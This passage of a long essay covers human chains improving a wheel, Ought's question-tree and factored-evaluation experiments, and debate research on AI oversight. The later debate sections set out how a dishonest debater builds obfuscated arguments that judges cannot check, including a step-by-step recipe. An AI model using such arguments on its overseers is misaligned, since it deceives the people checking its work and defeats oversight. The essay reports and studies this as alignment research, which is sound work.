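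Ought noticed early that when the other players are strangers, it is hard to be confident that none of them has introduced a mistake. Some players had introduced mistakes, and Ought responded by moving to small teams that played together repeatedly. A relay produces only one copy of the work, so its answer cannot be compared with a second one, as de Prony's could, or outvoted by others.

### A wheel that improved from hand to hand

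Chains of people did well on a different kind of problem. In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which people worked one after another to improve a wheel. The researchers wanted to know how people came to make such good bows and kayaks. One explanation is that our ancestors reasoned well about cause and effect. Another is that each generation kept the changes that happened to work, so the tools improved even though nobody understood them.

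The wheel stood about as high as a table and rolled down a sloping track roughly a metre long. Each of its four spokes had a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions, which allows 12⁴ = 20,736 settings. The wheel's speed depended on how easily it spun and how much push it got at the start. A wheel is easier to spin when its weights are close to the axle, for the same reason that skaters turn faster with their arms pulled in. It gets a better push at the start when the weights at the top and on the downhill side sit further out. Moving weights outwards for a better start therefore also makes the wheel harder to spin.

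In Lille, 140 students took part in chains of five. Each student had five trials, with no time limit. In each trial, they chose settings on a computer, watched the wheel roll, and saw its speed. Every student after the first could see their predecessor's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next student's first two, so they had a reason to pass on useful settings.

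In the 14 chains that passed on only settings and speeds, the first students' wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour on their last attempt, and the fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed about 70 per cent of the gap over four handovers.

Afterwards the students took a test of how well they understood the wheel. For each of ten pairs, they had to say which wheel would be faster, or that there was no difference. The first students in the chain got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5, while guessing would have given about 3.3. Although the wheels had become much faster, the later students understood them no better on this test than the first.

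Another 14 chains could also pass on a theory of up to 340 characters, which began "The wheel covers the distance faster when". This made no clear difference to the wheels' speed, although one might have expected it to help, since players in the relay had suffered from poor explanations. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 received one about the push at the start, 6 received one that covered both, and 18 received an irrelevant one.

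The theories narrowed students' understanding, though they did not make the wheels worse. Students who had read that weights belong near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than others on the test questions about that principle and worse on the questions about the push at the start. Students who had read the opposite theory showed the reverse pattern. A theory that covered only one principle seems to have kept them from trying the settings that would have shown them the other. Derex and his colleagues checked this by looking at students who had received no theory and happened to build only balanced wheels, and found the same lopsided understanding. With two principles, the gain on one roughly made up for the loss on the other. The researchers expect a worse result for something like a bow, where many things matter at once and a theory about one of them leaves all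 the others unexplored.

This complicates the advice to write good notes in a relay. "Write a fast primality test" is a task the next player can carry out, while "The trick is to think about primes" is a hint about where to look. If the hint is wrong or only half right, the whole chain of players may keep looking there.

### Whether the understanding really stood still

The result on understanding drew immediate objections. Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the study, praised it in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* but pointed out that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students avoided settings that would have been bad on both counts, so they had not moved the weights at random.

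François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. "No difference" was one of the three options for each of the ten questions, but it was never the right answer. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* suggests that students might have expected each option to be right about equally often, and so have answered up to a third of the questions wrongly. The Lyon group built a copy of the wheel, wrote 24-question tests without that option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time understanding improved along with speed. In a further experiment, reported in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022), both still improved when people received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors.

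A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024) reports that the wheels again got faster. Their test used the ten original pairs of wheels without the "no difference" option. Scores rose only slightly, and people who built faster wheels did not score higher, so the faulty option cannot be the whole explanation. Högberg and colleagues blame the test itself, in which people compare two finished wheels although they have practised building one.

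They also marked the written theories on a scale from 0 to 4. The marks rose by about 0.4 per person over the first four people in each chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. The fifth person's theories were worse, probably because these participants knew that nobody would read them. This is decent evidence that something accumulated along the chains, but some of it may have been text rather than understanding. Everyone in Gothenburg received the previous person's theory, so they could get a higher mark by copying a good sentence and adding half a line.

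So the claim that understanding did not improve is doubtful. The weaker claim, that people in a chain can greatly improve something without fully understanding it, has held up. *Cultural evolution* (2021) describes something similar outside the laboratory among the Hadza, one of the last foraging peoples, whose hunters make sophisticated bows but only partly understand why they work.

### A score after every attempt

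The best evidence on why the wheel chains improved comes from a later experiment that made understanding impossible for some participants. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex moved the task online and recruited 900 people. One group adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Another saw only four sliders and a payment, and did not know that a wheel was involved, although the payments were exactly those the wheel would have earned. For the last group, a computer had shuffled the payments among the settings at random, so there was no pattern to understand. A setting always paid the same amount within a chain, but the payments for neighbouring settings did not help predict that amount.

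In a second version, the task was to make a wheel with one heavier weight roll as slowly as possible without getting stuck. Each attempt could earn up to 40 pence, and the average payment rose from one person in the chain to the next in every group:

| What participants worked with | Gain per person in the chain, fast wheel | Gain per person in the chain, slow wheel |
|---|---|---|
| A visible wheel | 1.2 pence | 0.7 pence |
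| Sliders, with the wheel's payments | 1.6 pence | 1.0 pence |
| Sliders, with shuffled payments | 1.3 pence | 1.0 pence |

People with the shuffled payments improved because they could remember what had paid best. If each person tries a few settings and passes on the best so far, that best tends to rise even if every new attempt is a blind guess. Reasoning also helped, as slider users with the wheel's payments earned about 11 pence more per attempt than those with shuffled ones in the first version, and about 4 pence more in the second. The first gap was larger partly because people like to start with all the sliders at the same distance, and those settings happened to pay well in that version. In the second version, the advantage came mostly from the first three people in the chain. After that, a rough idea of what works was too imprecise for choosing the next small change. Seeing the wheel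 made no difference to their earnings.

This probably explains much of the contrast with the programs. After each attempt, a wheel builder saw the wheel's speed and could compare it with the speeds of the inherited wheels, so builders could judge an earlier choice without understanding it. When an experiment went wrong, the inherited settings were still on the screen, and many people in Gothenburg started with a wheel slower than those they had inherited before improving on them. Project Euler, by contrast, marks an answer as right or wrong, so the players on A Scoop of Blancmange could not learn from the website that they were off by a hundred-millionth. If the player on turn 20 made the code worse, the player on turn 21 got no sign that turn 19 had been better.

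With the wheels, people also had far less to hand over than in the relay. The state of a wheel is four numbers, and people received two wheels with their speeds, which they could read in a few seconds. In the relay, the handover could be ten pages of notes and a program.

Programmers can score their own work by writing tests, as Ought advised, and some puzzles come with a test. Prize Strings asks how many attendance records over 30 days would earn a pupil a prize, and the website gives the answer for 4 days (43). Any player could check the program immediately by running it on the 4-day case. This was the puzzle that the players finished in three attempts, though it is only one puzzle and may have been easy.

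Some chains would have failed even with a score. Small changes to a wheel usually lead to small changes in its speed, so people can find a good one by trial and error. But small improvements don't turn a program that counts sums by their first number into the right program. Someone has to drop that approach and think of another. The wheel task also didn't need to be divided, since each person worked on the whole wheel. Derex and his colleagues did not have anyone make all 25 attempts alone, so their experiment, like the relay, doesn't show how much the handovers reduced performance.

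Ought did not continue the relay, but in 2019 it went on with another kind of experiment, which it had begun alongside the relay in late 2018. The software for this experiment arranges sub-questions in a tree and shows each person only their own.

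## Question trees for reading comprehension

The software, Mosaic, gives every question its own screen, called a workspace. Ought explained in May 2018 that the person who opens a workspace can answer the question, keep notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for a different person, who does not see the rest of the tree. Their answer then appears in the workspace above, where it can help answer the larger question.

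Suppose a story is about a woman selling her late father's boat, and the question is why she turns down the first buyer. She refuses because the boat has her mother's name and the buyer wants to change it. Someone might split the question into two sub-questions: "What does the first buyer plan to do with the boat?" and "How does she treat the boat?" The person given the second reads that she repaints the name on the hull every spring, and answers, "She looks after it well." That answer is correct, but it omits that the name is her mother's, which the person had no reason to mention.

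Mosaic limits what one person can do, because anyone who could read the whole story with no time limit would not need sub-questions. A workspace can have a time budget, which people use for their own work or pass on to sub-questions. Someone with ten minutes might use two and give four to each of two sub-questions. A workspace can also limit how many characters go in and out. Questions refer to long material through pointers, so a question about a story need not contain the story.

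Ought first considered having a manager assign the work. This proved harder than expected, so it used a scheduler instead. The scheduler keeps two people out of the same workspace, spreads the work evenly over the main questions, and makes sure people finish the sub-questions before anyone returns to the question above.

### Seven sessions of SAT questions

Towards the end of 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations, for a total of about 50 hours of people's time. In six of the sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Every session except the last was timed, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

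People had only ninety seconds to read a question, look at some text and write something useful. The organisers concluded that this limit did force people to split the work, but that the frantic pace might make the problem harder than necessary. They came to prefer limiting the text, for instance to 400 characters in and out of each workspace, so that people could think about a small piece for as long as they liked.

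The participants also needed to agree on habits, such as whether to use all the time they were given or return what they couldn't use well. Someone deep in the tree can't easily judge this, because they don't know how much the main answer depends on their question. The group collected proposed rules in a shared document, but not everyone was following them yet.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, confirmed that participants in the early experiments knew the research behind them, which made them unusually well prepared. He said the experiments changed a lot from week to week and were meant to get good feedback on the set-up rather than data on the larger question.

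### Six to twenty-four times as long

According to Ought, questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours when split. The overhead depends on which ends of the two ranges belong together:

| Time for one person | If the tree takes 1 hour | If the tree takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 times as long | 24 times as long |
| 10 minutes | 6 times as long | 12 times as long |

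If questions that are slow for one person are also slow for the tree, the figure is about 12. All of these figures are minimums because Ought wrote "at least".

It is unclear, however, whether these hours were working time, added up over everyone who contributed, or time on the clock. Working time fits fairly well, because in the second session 7 to 10 people worked on five questions in one hour, which allows at most 1.4 to 2 hours of working time per question. But Ought also blamed the one-hour limit for the groups solving only a few of the questions they tried, which sounds more like time on the clock. If a group of that size needed one to two hours by the clock for five questions at once, each question took 1.4 to 4 hours of working time, and the overhead was between 8 and 48.

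Participants also spent part of each session discussing strategy, but Ought doesn't say how much. It also doesn't explain how it arrived at the 5 to 10 minutes, or whether that includes reading the passage, which matters because a test taker reads a passage once and then answers several questions about it. Most of the trees never finished, so the 1 to 2 hours must be partly an estimate.

The figure also combines two kinds of overhead. Writing down every sub-question and answer takes time even for a person who does the whole tree alone. Isolation adds to this when people misunderstand each other or leave out something important. Ought's December report does not include the comparison with a single person that Ought had planned in July, so it is unclear how much of the overhead came from people not seeing the whole problem.

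Ought hesitated to draw conclusions, but if pressed would call factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time. It also thought that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. The forecast about SAT questions comes from people who wanted the method to work, but they had watched it closely and had little reason to overstate its success in a progress report where they admitted so much else.

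To save time, Ought added "oracles", people with all the background information and no limit on their budget. They directly answer the sub-questions that would reveal least about whether splitting works. For example, an oracle can count the speakers in a paragraph if everyone agrees that a group could do it.

But an oracle weakens the isolation. Someone who has read the whole story may well add that the name on the boat is the mother's, because they know it matters. A tree that succeeds with oracles also depends on someone who sees the whole problem to judge which branches would have been easy.

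### Why the trees get so large

If everybody asks three sub-questions, a tree with four levels below the main question has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 workspaces. At 90 seconds each, these take three hours. The 40 workspaces with sub-questions need a second turn when the answers come back, which adds an hour. One more level would add 243 workspaces.

The explosive growth of a question tree does not come from reading a long text in pieces. If a passage has 4,000 characters and each person can read 400, ten people can read it between them. If each writes an 80-character answer, two more people can combine five answers each, and a third can combine the two results. That makes 13 workspaces, ignoring the space taken up by the question, and a passage twice as long needs only about twice as many.

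Question trees have trouble when the answer depends on how the parts of the passage relate. If the answer depends on connecting two of the ten pieces and nobody knows which two, there are 45 pairs to compare. If it depends on three, there are 120 combinations. Someone in the tree has to ask for each comparison, whereas a person who reads the whole passage makes many of them without noticing, because he or she still remembers the mother's name when the buyer mentions repainting.

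The ten readers' answers contain only what they were asked about, so a new question about the same passage may need ten readers again.

Ought hoped to train a machine to imitate the results of a tree without running all of it, so large trees did not worry it in principle. But an experiment with people has to run the whole tree, with someone available for every workspace.

### From producing answers to checking them

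In March 2019, Ought switched from these experiments in *factored generation*, which splits up the work of producing an answer, to experiments in *factored evaluation*, which splits up the work of checking an answer that someone else produced. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant might have to decide whether "dog" or "cat" is a better answer to the question of what the nouns are.

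The size of the trees was one reason for the change. Oracles, experts who know the answers, could summarise whole branches, but somebody still had to choose which branches to work through. The toughest test would leave that choice to an opponent who wins by finding a place where splitting fails. A test with oracles and such an opponent is already close to factored evaluation.

Ought also saw little point in having people rebuild an answer from fragments if experts could already produce a good one. Checking the experts' work would be enough, and checking is often easier than solving. Ought's example is a Sudoku, which is much quicker to check than to fill in.

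Sudoku is also ideal for splitting. A finished grid needs 27 checks, one for each row, column and box, and each can be done by someone who hasn't seen the others. Another person can confirm that the printed numbers haven't been changed. There is no such list of checks for the claim that a critic secretly dislikes an album. Checking that claim may still be easier than writing it, but someone has to work out what to check.

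The remaining reason came from machine learning. A tree that produces answers provides examples for a machine to copy. If the machine can't copy them exactly, its training also has to distinguish harmless departures from serious ones. Examples alone don't provide that information, but a procedure that picks the better of two answers does.

These are good reasons for an organisation that wants to train machines, but the change means that a success would prove less about how far reasoning can be split among people. Experts who have read the whole text find the right answer, and the people with fragments only have to recognise it next to a wrong one.

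### A judge who may read 650 characters

In the new game, a judge has to decide, for example, what a critic in the music magazine *Pitchfork* thinks of an album. The judge may read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, so can't read the whole review. Two experts have read it, and each offers an answer. One expert is honest, and the other is malicious and tries to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer.

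The judge may ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answer each question, and a new judge, who knows nothing about the earlier judges, decides which of the two answers to trust. That judge can also ask questions, which further judges settle in the same way, until a judge can choose without asking anything. If everything a judge reads counts towards the limit, a judge who asks all six questions has about 70 characters each for the main question, the two answers and the six replies.

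Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains why the game needs a malicious expert. Someone considering laser eye surgery may have to rely on advisers who know much more and care only about how highly they are rated. If a judge can reward the better answer even when an expert is trying to deceive them, such advisers have a reason to be helpful. The first experiments used questions with clear right and wrong answers, so the organisers could tell whether the judge had chosen well.

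In a talk in June 2019, Stuhlmüller went through an example from a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. Three of the questions were roughly these:

| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could Project Habakkuk have worked? | No, the approach had fundamental problems | Yes, if military commanders had not opposed it |
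| How strong is the argument that the television show *MythBusters* proved one can build a boat out of pykrete? | There are claims that refute it | It is a strong argument |
| Is it true that the people on the show doubted it would work at scale? | A quotation saying that they built a small boat but doubted that one could build an aircraft carrier | A quotation saying, among other things, that pykrete is bulletproof |

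Someone who has never heard of the project can easily make the last choice, because only one of the quotations is about the size of the boat. The result then helps answer the questions higher in the tree. The doubts are real, so the argument from the show is weak, and that counts against the answer that the project could have worked.

However, between the second and third questions, a judge has to decide whether the doubts, if real, would refute the argument. The judge can't decide this from a quotation. They need to know that the project was about a huge ship, which they will only know if someone included it in the question.

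Quotations are the only thing in the game that nobody can fake, because the rules forbid lying about the words or where they appear in the text. But a truthful quotation can still mislead. If a critic calls an album "a masterpiece of self-indulgence", the malicious expert can quote just "a masterpiece". The judge can ask for the next few words, but has to think of doing so and use one of the six questions.

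The two experts also had unequal incentives. Stuhlmüller said that the malicious expert earned a reward for fooling the judge, while the honest expert was instructed to be accurate and, for the time being, earned no reward. If an honest answer lost, it might have been because the judge lacked context or because the honest expert tried less hard than the malicious one.

### Two months without an answer

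By October 2019, more than 60 people were working on the experiments for a combined total of over 150 hours a week. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on these reading questions. Showing this would require the judge to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert.

Ought had expected that players trying to win would develop good strategies if it set the rules and gave them feedback. Some useful tactics emerged, but many worked only for these particular rules or for *Pitchfork* reviews. Neither the players nor Ought's staff found it easy to invent better ones. Ought concluded that a few people needed to focus fully on strategy, preferably people with a background in probability and logic.

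One strategy was to divide each expert's answer into separate claims and ask for evidence for each. Another was to ask the experts how likely each answer was to be right and which parts of it might mislead. A judge could also always start by asking the experts how to choose between the answers, and then follow their method. That moves the difficulty to another judge, who has to choose between an honest method and a malicious one. The last strategy was to have both experts write out their complete arguments at the start, in a fixed format, and then to check those arguments. Ought thought none of these was enough by itself.

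Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or clicked the wrong answer. These mistakes matter more in a tree than in ordinary work, because judges higher up rely on the result without seeing what it was based on. If a decision depends on five judges in a row and each is right nine times out of ten, all five will be right only 59 per cent of the time.

Ought responded by looking into *ensembling*, giving the same sub-task to several people and letting them vote. If three judges vote on each of those five decisions and their mistakes are independent, each vote is right 97 per cent of the time and all five are right 87 per cent of the time. Ensembling takes three times as many judges, though, and it helps little when a question is badly worded, because all three are likely to misread it in the same way, as de Prony's paired clerks could.

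Trees could still grow too large after the switch to evaluation. In what Ought called an extreme example, one tree ran for more than two months without reaching a decision on the main question. By then it had 42 sub-questions, and 22 people had worked on its 195 assignments. That is about nine assignments per person, so people probably spent much of the two months waiting for others to take their turns. Each question needs two experts to answer it and a judge to decide, and the judge may have to come back several times.

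A tree can reach 42 sub-questions in just two levels. If every judge asks all six questions, the first level has 6 sub-questions and the second has 36. A third level adds 216. Ensembling can make the tree much larger. If three judges work on each question and each asks six of their own, there are 18 sub-questions on the first level and 324 on the second.

Ought introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch so that trees could be finished. The two experts agree on one path through the tree and explore only that path. On every other question, one expert accepts the other's answer. With six questions per judge, a full tree four levels deep has 1,554 sub-questions, while a single path has only four that the experts still dispute.

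The argument for this is sensible. The experts know the text, so they can see where they really disagree, and a judge who gets the hardest branch right would probably have got the easy ones right too. The malicious expert also has a strong incentive to steer towards the branch where a judge is most likely to make a mistake.

But the rule makes the test depend on the experts' choice. If the honest expert concedes a point that later turns out to matter, no judge will look at it. A misleading answer can also consist of several claims that are each nearly true and mislead only in combination, and following one path examines only one of them. The rule also leaves much of the thinking to people who have read everything, because the judges no longer have to decide where to look, which was the hard part in the earlier trees.

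In Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2022, the team recalled that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, they could not easily tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task.

A wrong decision in the game could come from a careless judge, an honest expert who made little effort, a poor strategy or a text that people cannot judge in fragments, and the result alone doesn't show which. Ought therefore decided in late 2019 to develop strategies itself and test them in smaller steps, beginning with trees one level deep. In its next study, people judged complete, pre-written arguments about film reviews one step at a time.

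## Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought published the study in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Each judge only estimated how likely one step of an argument was to hold. Unlike in the 650-character game, judges did not have to think of their own questions.

### Claims about film reviews

An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure whether the claim was true or false. They then argued for the claim, even if they thought it was false, using subclaims backed by quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step using only further quotations.

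Ought showed judges three versions of each argument:

| Version | What one judge saw | Steps per argument | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | The claim | 1 | 826 |
| One level | The claim, with quotations for and against it | 1 | 344 |
| Two levels | Either the claim with its subclaims, or one subclaim with its quotations, plus rebuttals | 4.2 on average | 1,552 |

In the one-level version, each side had 200 characters of quotations, or about 35 words. In the two-level version, the judge at the top had to estimate how likely the claim was to be true, assuming the subclaims were true. Other judges decided whether the quotations supported the subclaims.

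Ought wrote 51 of these trees and analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. According to the experts, 24 of the 49 claims were true and 25 were false. The judges made 2,722 judgments in all.

### One bad step sinks the claim

Ought combined the steps with a weakest-link rule, under which a claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed. This rule is right for an argument that needs all its steps, because such an argument fails if even one necessary subclaim has no support in the review, however good the rest is.

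Ought passed a step if a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates was above a chosen threshold. A percentile is the value a given percentage of the way up a list sorted from lowest to highest. The 50th percentile is the middle estimate, and the 25th percentile of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent is 17.5 per cent. Choosing a low percentile makes the result depend mainly on the most doubtful judges.

Ought scored the results in three ways. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall is the share of true claims that are accepted. Accuracy is the share of all claims that are correctly accepted or rejected. Ought cared most about precision because it mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims.

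Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. They could not guess the answers from general knowledge, so any success with the trees had to come from the arguments.

For the two-level trees, the outcome depended heavily on the percentile and the threshold:

| Percentile and threshold | Accepted claims | True ones among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
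|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st, 29% | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The good results in the top row come from settings that Ought chose by searching the finished data for the ones that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80 per cent. The same search raised the accuracy of judges who saw only the claims to 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim. With the more ordinary settings in the third row, the judges classified 29 of the 49 claims correctly. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in eight.

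The best settings also effectively gave every judge a veto. Seven or eight people judged a typical step, so the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate. A tree collected about 32 judgments, and its claim failed if one judge put one step well below 23 per cent. This probably worked because the judges were too trusting. They disagreed widely about the same step, but their average was usually above 50 per cent even when the claim was false, so a strong doubt was better evidence than an approval. However, one careless judge can make a true claim fail, and a step that happens to get more judges is more likely to fail.

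A simpler count shows that people who saw only one step did sometimes catch a bad argument. Ought took the 25th percentile of each step and found a step below 25 per cent in nine of the trees for false claims, but in only one of the trees for true claims.

It is less clear that splitting the argument further helped. With settings fitted to it, the one-level version reached a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65. Ought does not claim that the two-level version was actually better. The judge at the top of a two-level tree could also see more text, up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals.

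The test conditions also favored success. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments, knew the purpose of the experiment, and picked claims that suited two-level trees. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree. Ought asked them whether they had picked up any context and discarded their judgments if they said yes, but people do not always notice when they are relying on something they remember.

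### Rich kids and slumming brats

Ought examined the errors under the settings in the third row to see why judges went wrong. It lists nine false claims that passed (its reported precision implies eight) and twelve true claims that failed.

One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who reads only these will reasonably picture teenagers. Anyone who has read the whole review knows that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, because one of the activists is a college graduate and other remarks also suggest that age. Ought roughly estimates that such a claim is more than 60 per cent likely to be true given the quotation alone and less than 10 per cent likely given the whole text.

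The opposing expert knew all this but had no good way to pass it on. The remarks about age were scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and it was hard to find 200 characters that would settle the matter, though in some other cases 300 would have been enough. The quotation is accurate and the judge reads it correctly, but the meaning of "kids" and "brats" depends on sentences elsewhere in the review. Someone who has read the review could supply that context by writing, "One of the activists has finished college." Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words for this reason. The judge then has to trust the sentence, or someone has to check it as a further step.

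Rebuttals made of quotations also failed when the argument left something out. In another tree, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the reviewer stressed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the excitement was about the politics. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges overlooked the gap, and the opposing expert could not point to it because there was no passage to quote for a connection the argument never made. Ought believed that overlooking such gaps contributed to eight of the nine false positives.

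### A favourable paragraph without a favourable sentence

Six of the true claims that failed had ambiguous or indirect evidence. Ought's example is a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, is a decent person worn down by everyday rudeness. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck that spews black smoke, and meets a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her new book. The paragraph as a whole is positive about the film, but no single sentence shows much about how good the film is.

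One missing fact would have corrected the judge in the activists example. In Ruth's case, there is no single passage that the claim's supporter could quote or its opponent could hide. The judge would need most of the paragraph, because the favourable impression comes from the choice of incidents and the way the reviewer tells them.

Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better. They might, but probably not under the weakest-link rule, which requires each step to hold on its own. If ten judges each see one sentence about Ruth and have to say whether it shows that the film is good, most will say it hardly does, and those steps will fail even though the sentences together support the claim. An expert could instead write the subclaim "The reviewer tells Ruth's troubles with sympathy", but then the expert has done the reading that the judges were supposed to share.

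### A flaw that neither debater can find

With the film reviews, the opposing expert knew what was wrong with a false claim. *Debate update* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) describes arguments in which the opponent knows the conclusion is false but cannot tell which step is wrong.

The researchers were testing debate, in which two people who know a subject defend different answers before a judge who knows less. They used physics questions about things like icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The first judges, hired online, did poor work. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five questions of a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

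In the structured version, the debaters broke their answers into smaller claims and followed one disputed claim from round to round, much as in Ought's Most Interesting Branch. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

Debaters who had to defend wrong answers found several tricks, and Barnes and Christiano found remedies for most of them. If a debater's claims were each true but misleading together, the honest debater could make the next round about which answer those claims favoured. If a debater used a vague word and later gave it whatever meaning was convenient, the opponent could question one of that debater's team-mates, who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement. The team-mate's partial view helps here because they cannot adapt the meaning to what happened later.

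They found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, a long argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but they do not reveal its factors, which nobody has found. Suppose a dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible values of its smaller factor into 100 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of the 100 claims is false, but would have to go a long way towards factoring the number to identify which one.

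If the ranges are equally likely to contain the factor, each claim is 99 per cent likely to be true. A judge who sees only one claim and estimates its probability correctly will give it 99 per cent, which passes any reasonable threshold. The other 99 steps will pass in the same way, so the argument will pass the weakest-link rule even though its conclusion is certainly false.

The judges' estimates are correct, but they leave out how the possible errors are related. An argument of 100 steps, each 99 per cent likely to hold, can be anything from nearly certain to certainly wrong:

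| How the possible errors are related | Chance that all 100 steps hold |
|---|---|
| The steps all stand or fall together | 99% |
| Each step can fail independently of the others | 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% |
| Exactly one step is false, and nobody knows which | 0% |

Nobody can tell which of these cases holds by looking at a single step, even with better judges or more votes per step. Someone could check steps at random, but they would need 50 checks for an even chance of finding the one false step in 100, and half a million checks if there were a million steps. Even in the middle case, each step would have to be about 99.9 per cent likely for the whole argument to be 90 per cent likely.

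### How to build such an argument

Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They worried more that people could easily produce the same effect with ordinary questions. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

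They also give a recipe in formal logic. Let F be the false answer, and let A be a statement that is as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater claims A and also claims "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so one of them must be false. If A is true, the false claim is "if A, then F"; otherwise it is A. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true has an even chance of attacking the wrong claim. The debater can then defend both claims in the same way, using a new statement of unknown truth for each. This gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each more than 99 per cent likely to be true.

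In a physics debate, the debater does much the same in plain language. They pick a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest person would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. They repeat this until they are defending something true or have made so many substantial false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily. They don't need to know where the mistake is, and they are better off not knowing.

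Judges could not reject arguments simply for being long and delicate, because the honest ones were too. One honest argument had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. Near the bottom of the argument, the debaters' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was almost certain or 96 per cent likely. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. Ought's judges, who disagreed widely over short quotations from film reviews, could hardly have met it.

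Honest arguments grow so long because experts often know more than they can spell out. A physicist may be rightly confident of an answer because a certain approach has worked on many similar problems. To convince a layperson, the physicist has to replace that experience with explicit steps, and the new argument may be so unlike the physicist's own thinking that neither of them could find a mistake in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly points out that a machine's own reasoning may be short while the version a human could judge is far too long to write out.

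In the discussion, one reader suggested an easy solution for arguments short enough to write out in full. Both debaters write everything down first, and each then looks for an unsupported sentence in the other's text. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works. But splitting was attractive because it offered the hope of trusting a huge argument after looking at a small part of it, and this solution gives up that hope.

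Trees of helpers who produce an answer have the same weakness. If someone splits a question into sub-questions that the helpers cannot reliably answer, the resulting tree may look just like a good one, and the only sure way to tell them apart is to unpack the whole tree.

The evidence for this consists of example arguments, without a count of how often judges reached the wrong decision. According to a reply to a reader's question, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts, so some flaws may be easier to find than the debaters believed. The logical point about 100 steps holds in any case, but it is unknown how often people run into it outside physics puzzles.

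The judge's reading time is not the main obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, in the standard theory of debate, the amount of a transcript that a judge must check grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the problem adds a fixed amount of checking. But the original theory gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so they can always find any flaw in an argument and lead the judge to it.

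### Betting on where the mistake is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the game so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One player, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and has to break that subclaim down in the next round. A human judges the last claim directly. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses if he was wrong in the other, and Bob's score is always the opposite of hers.

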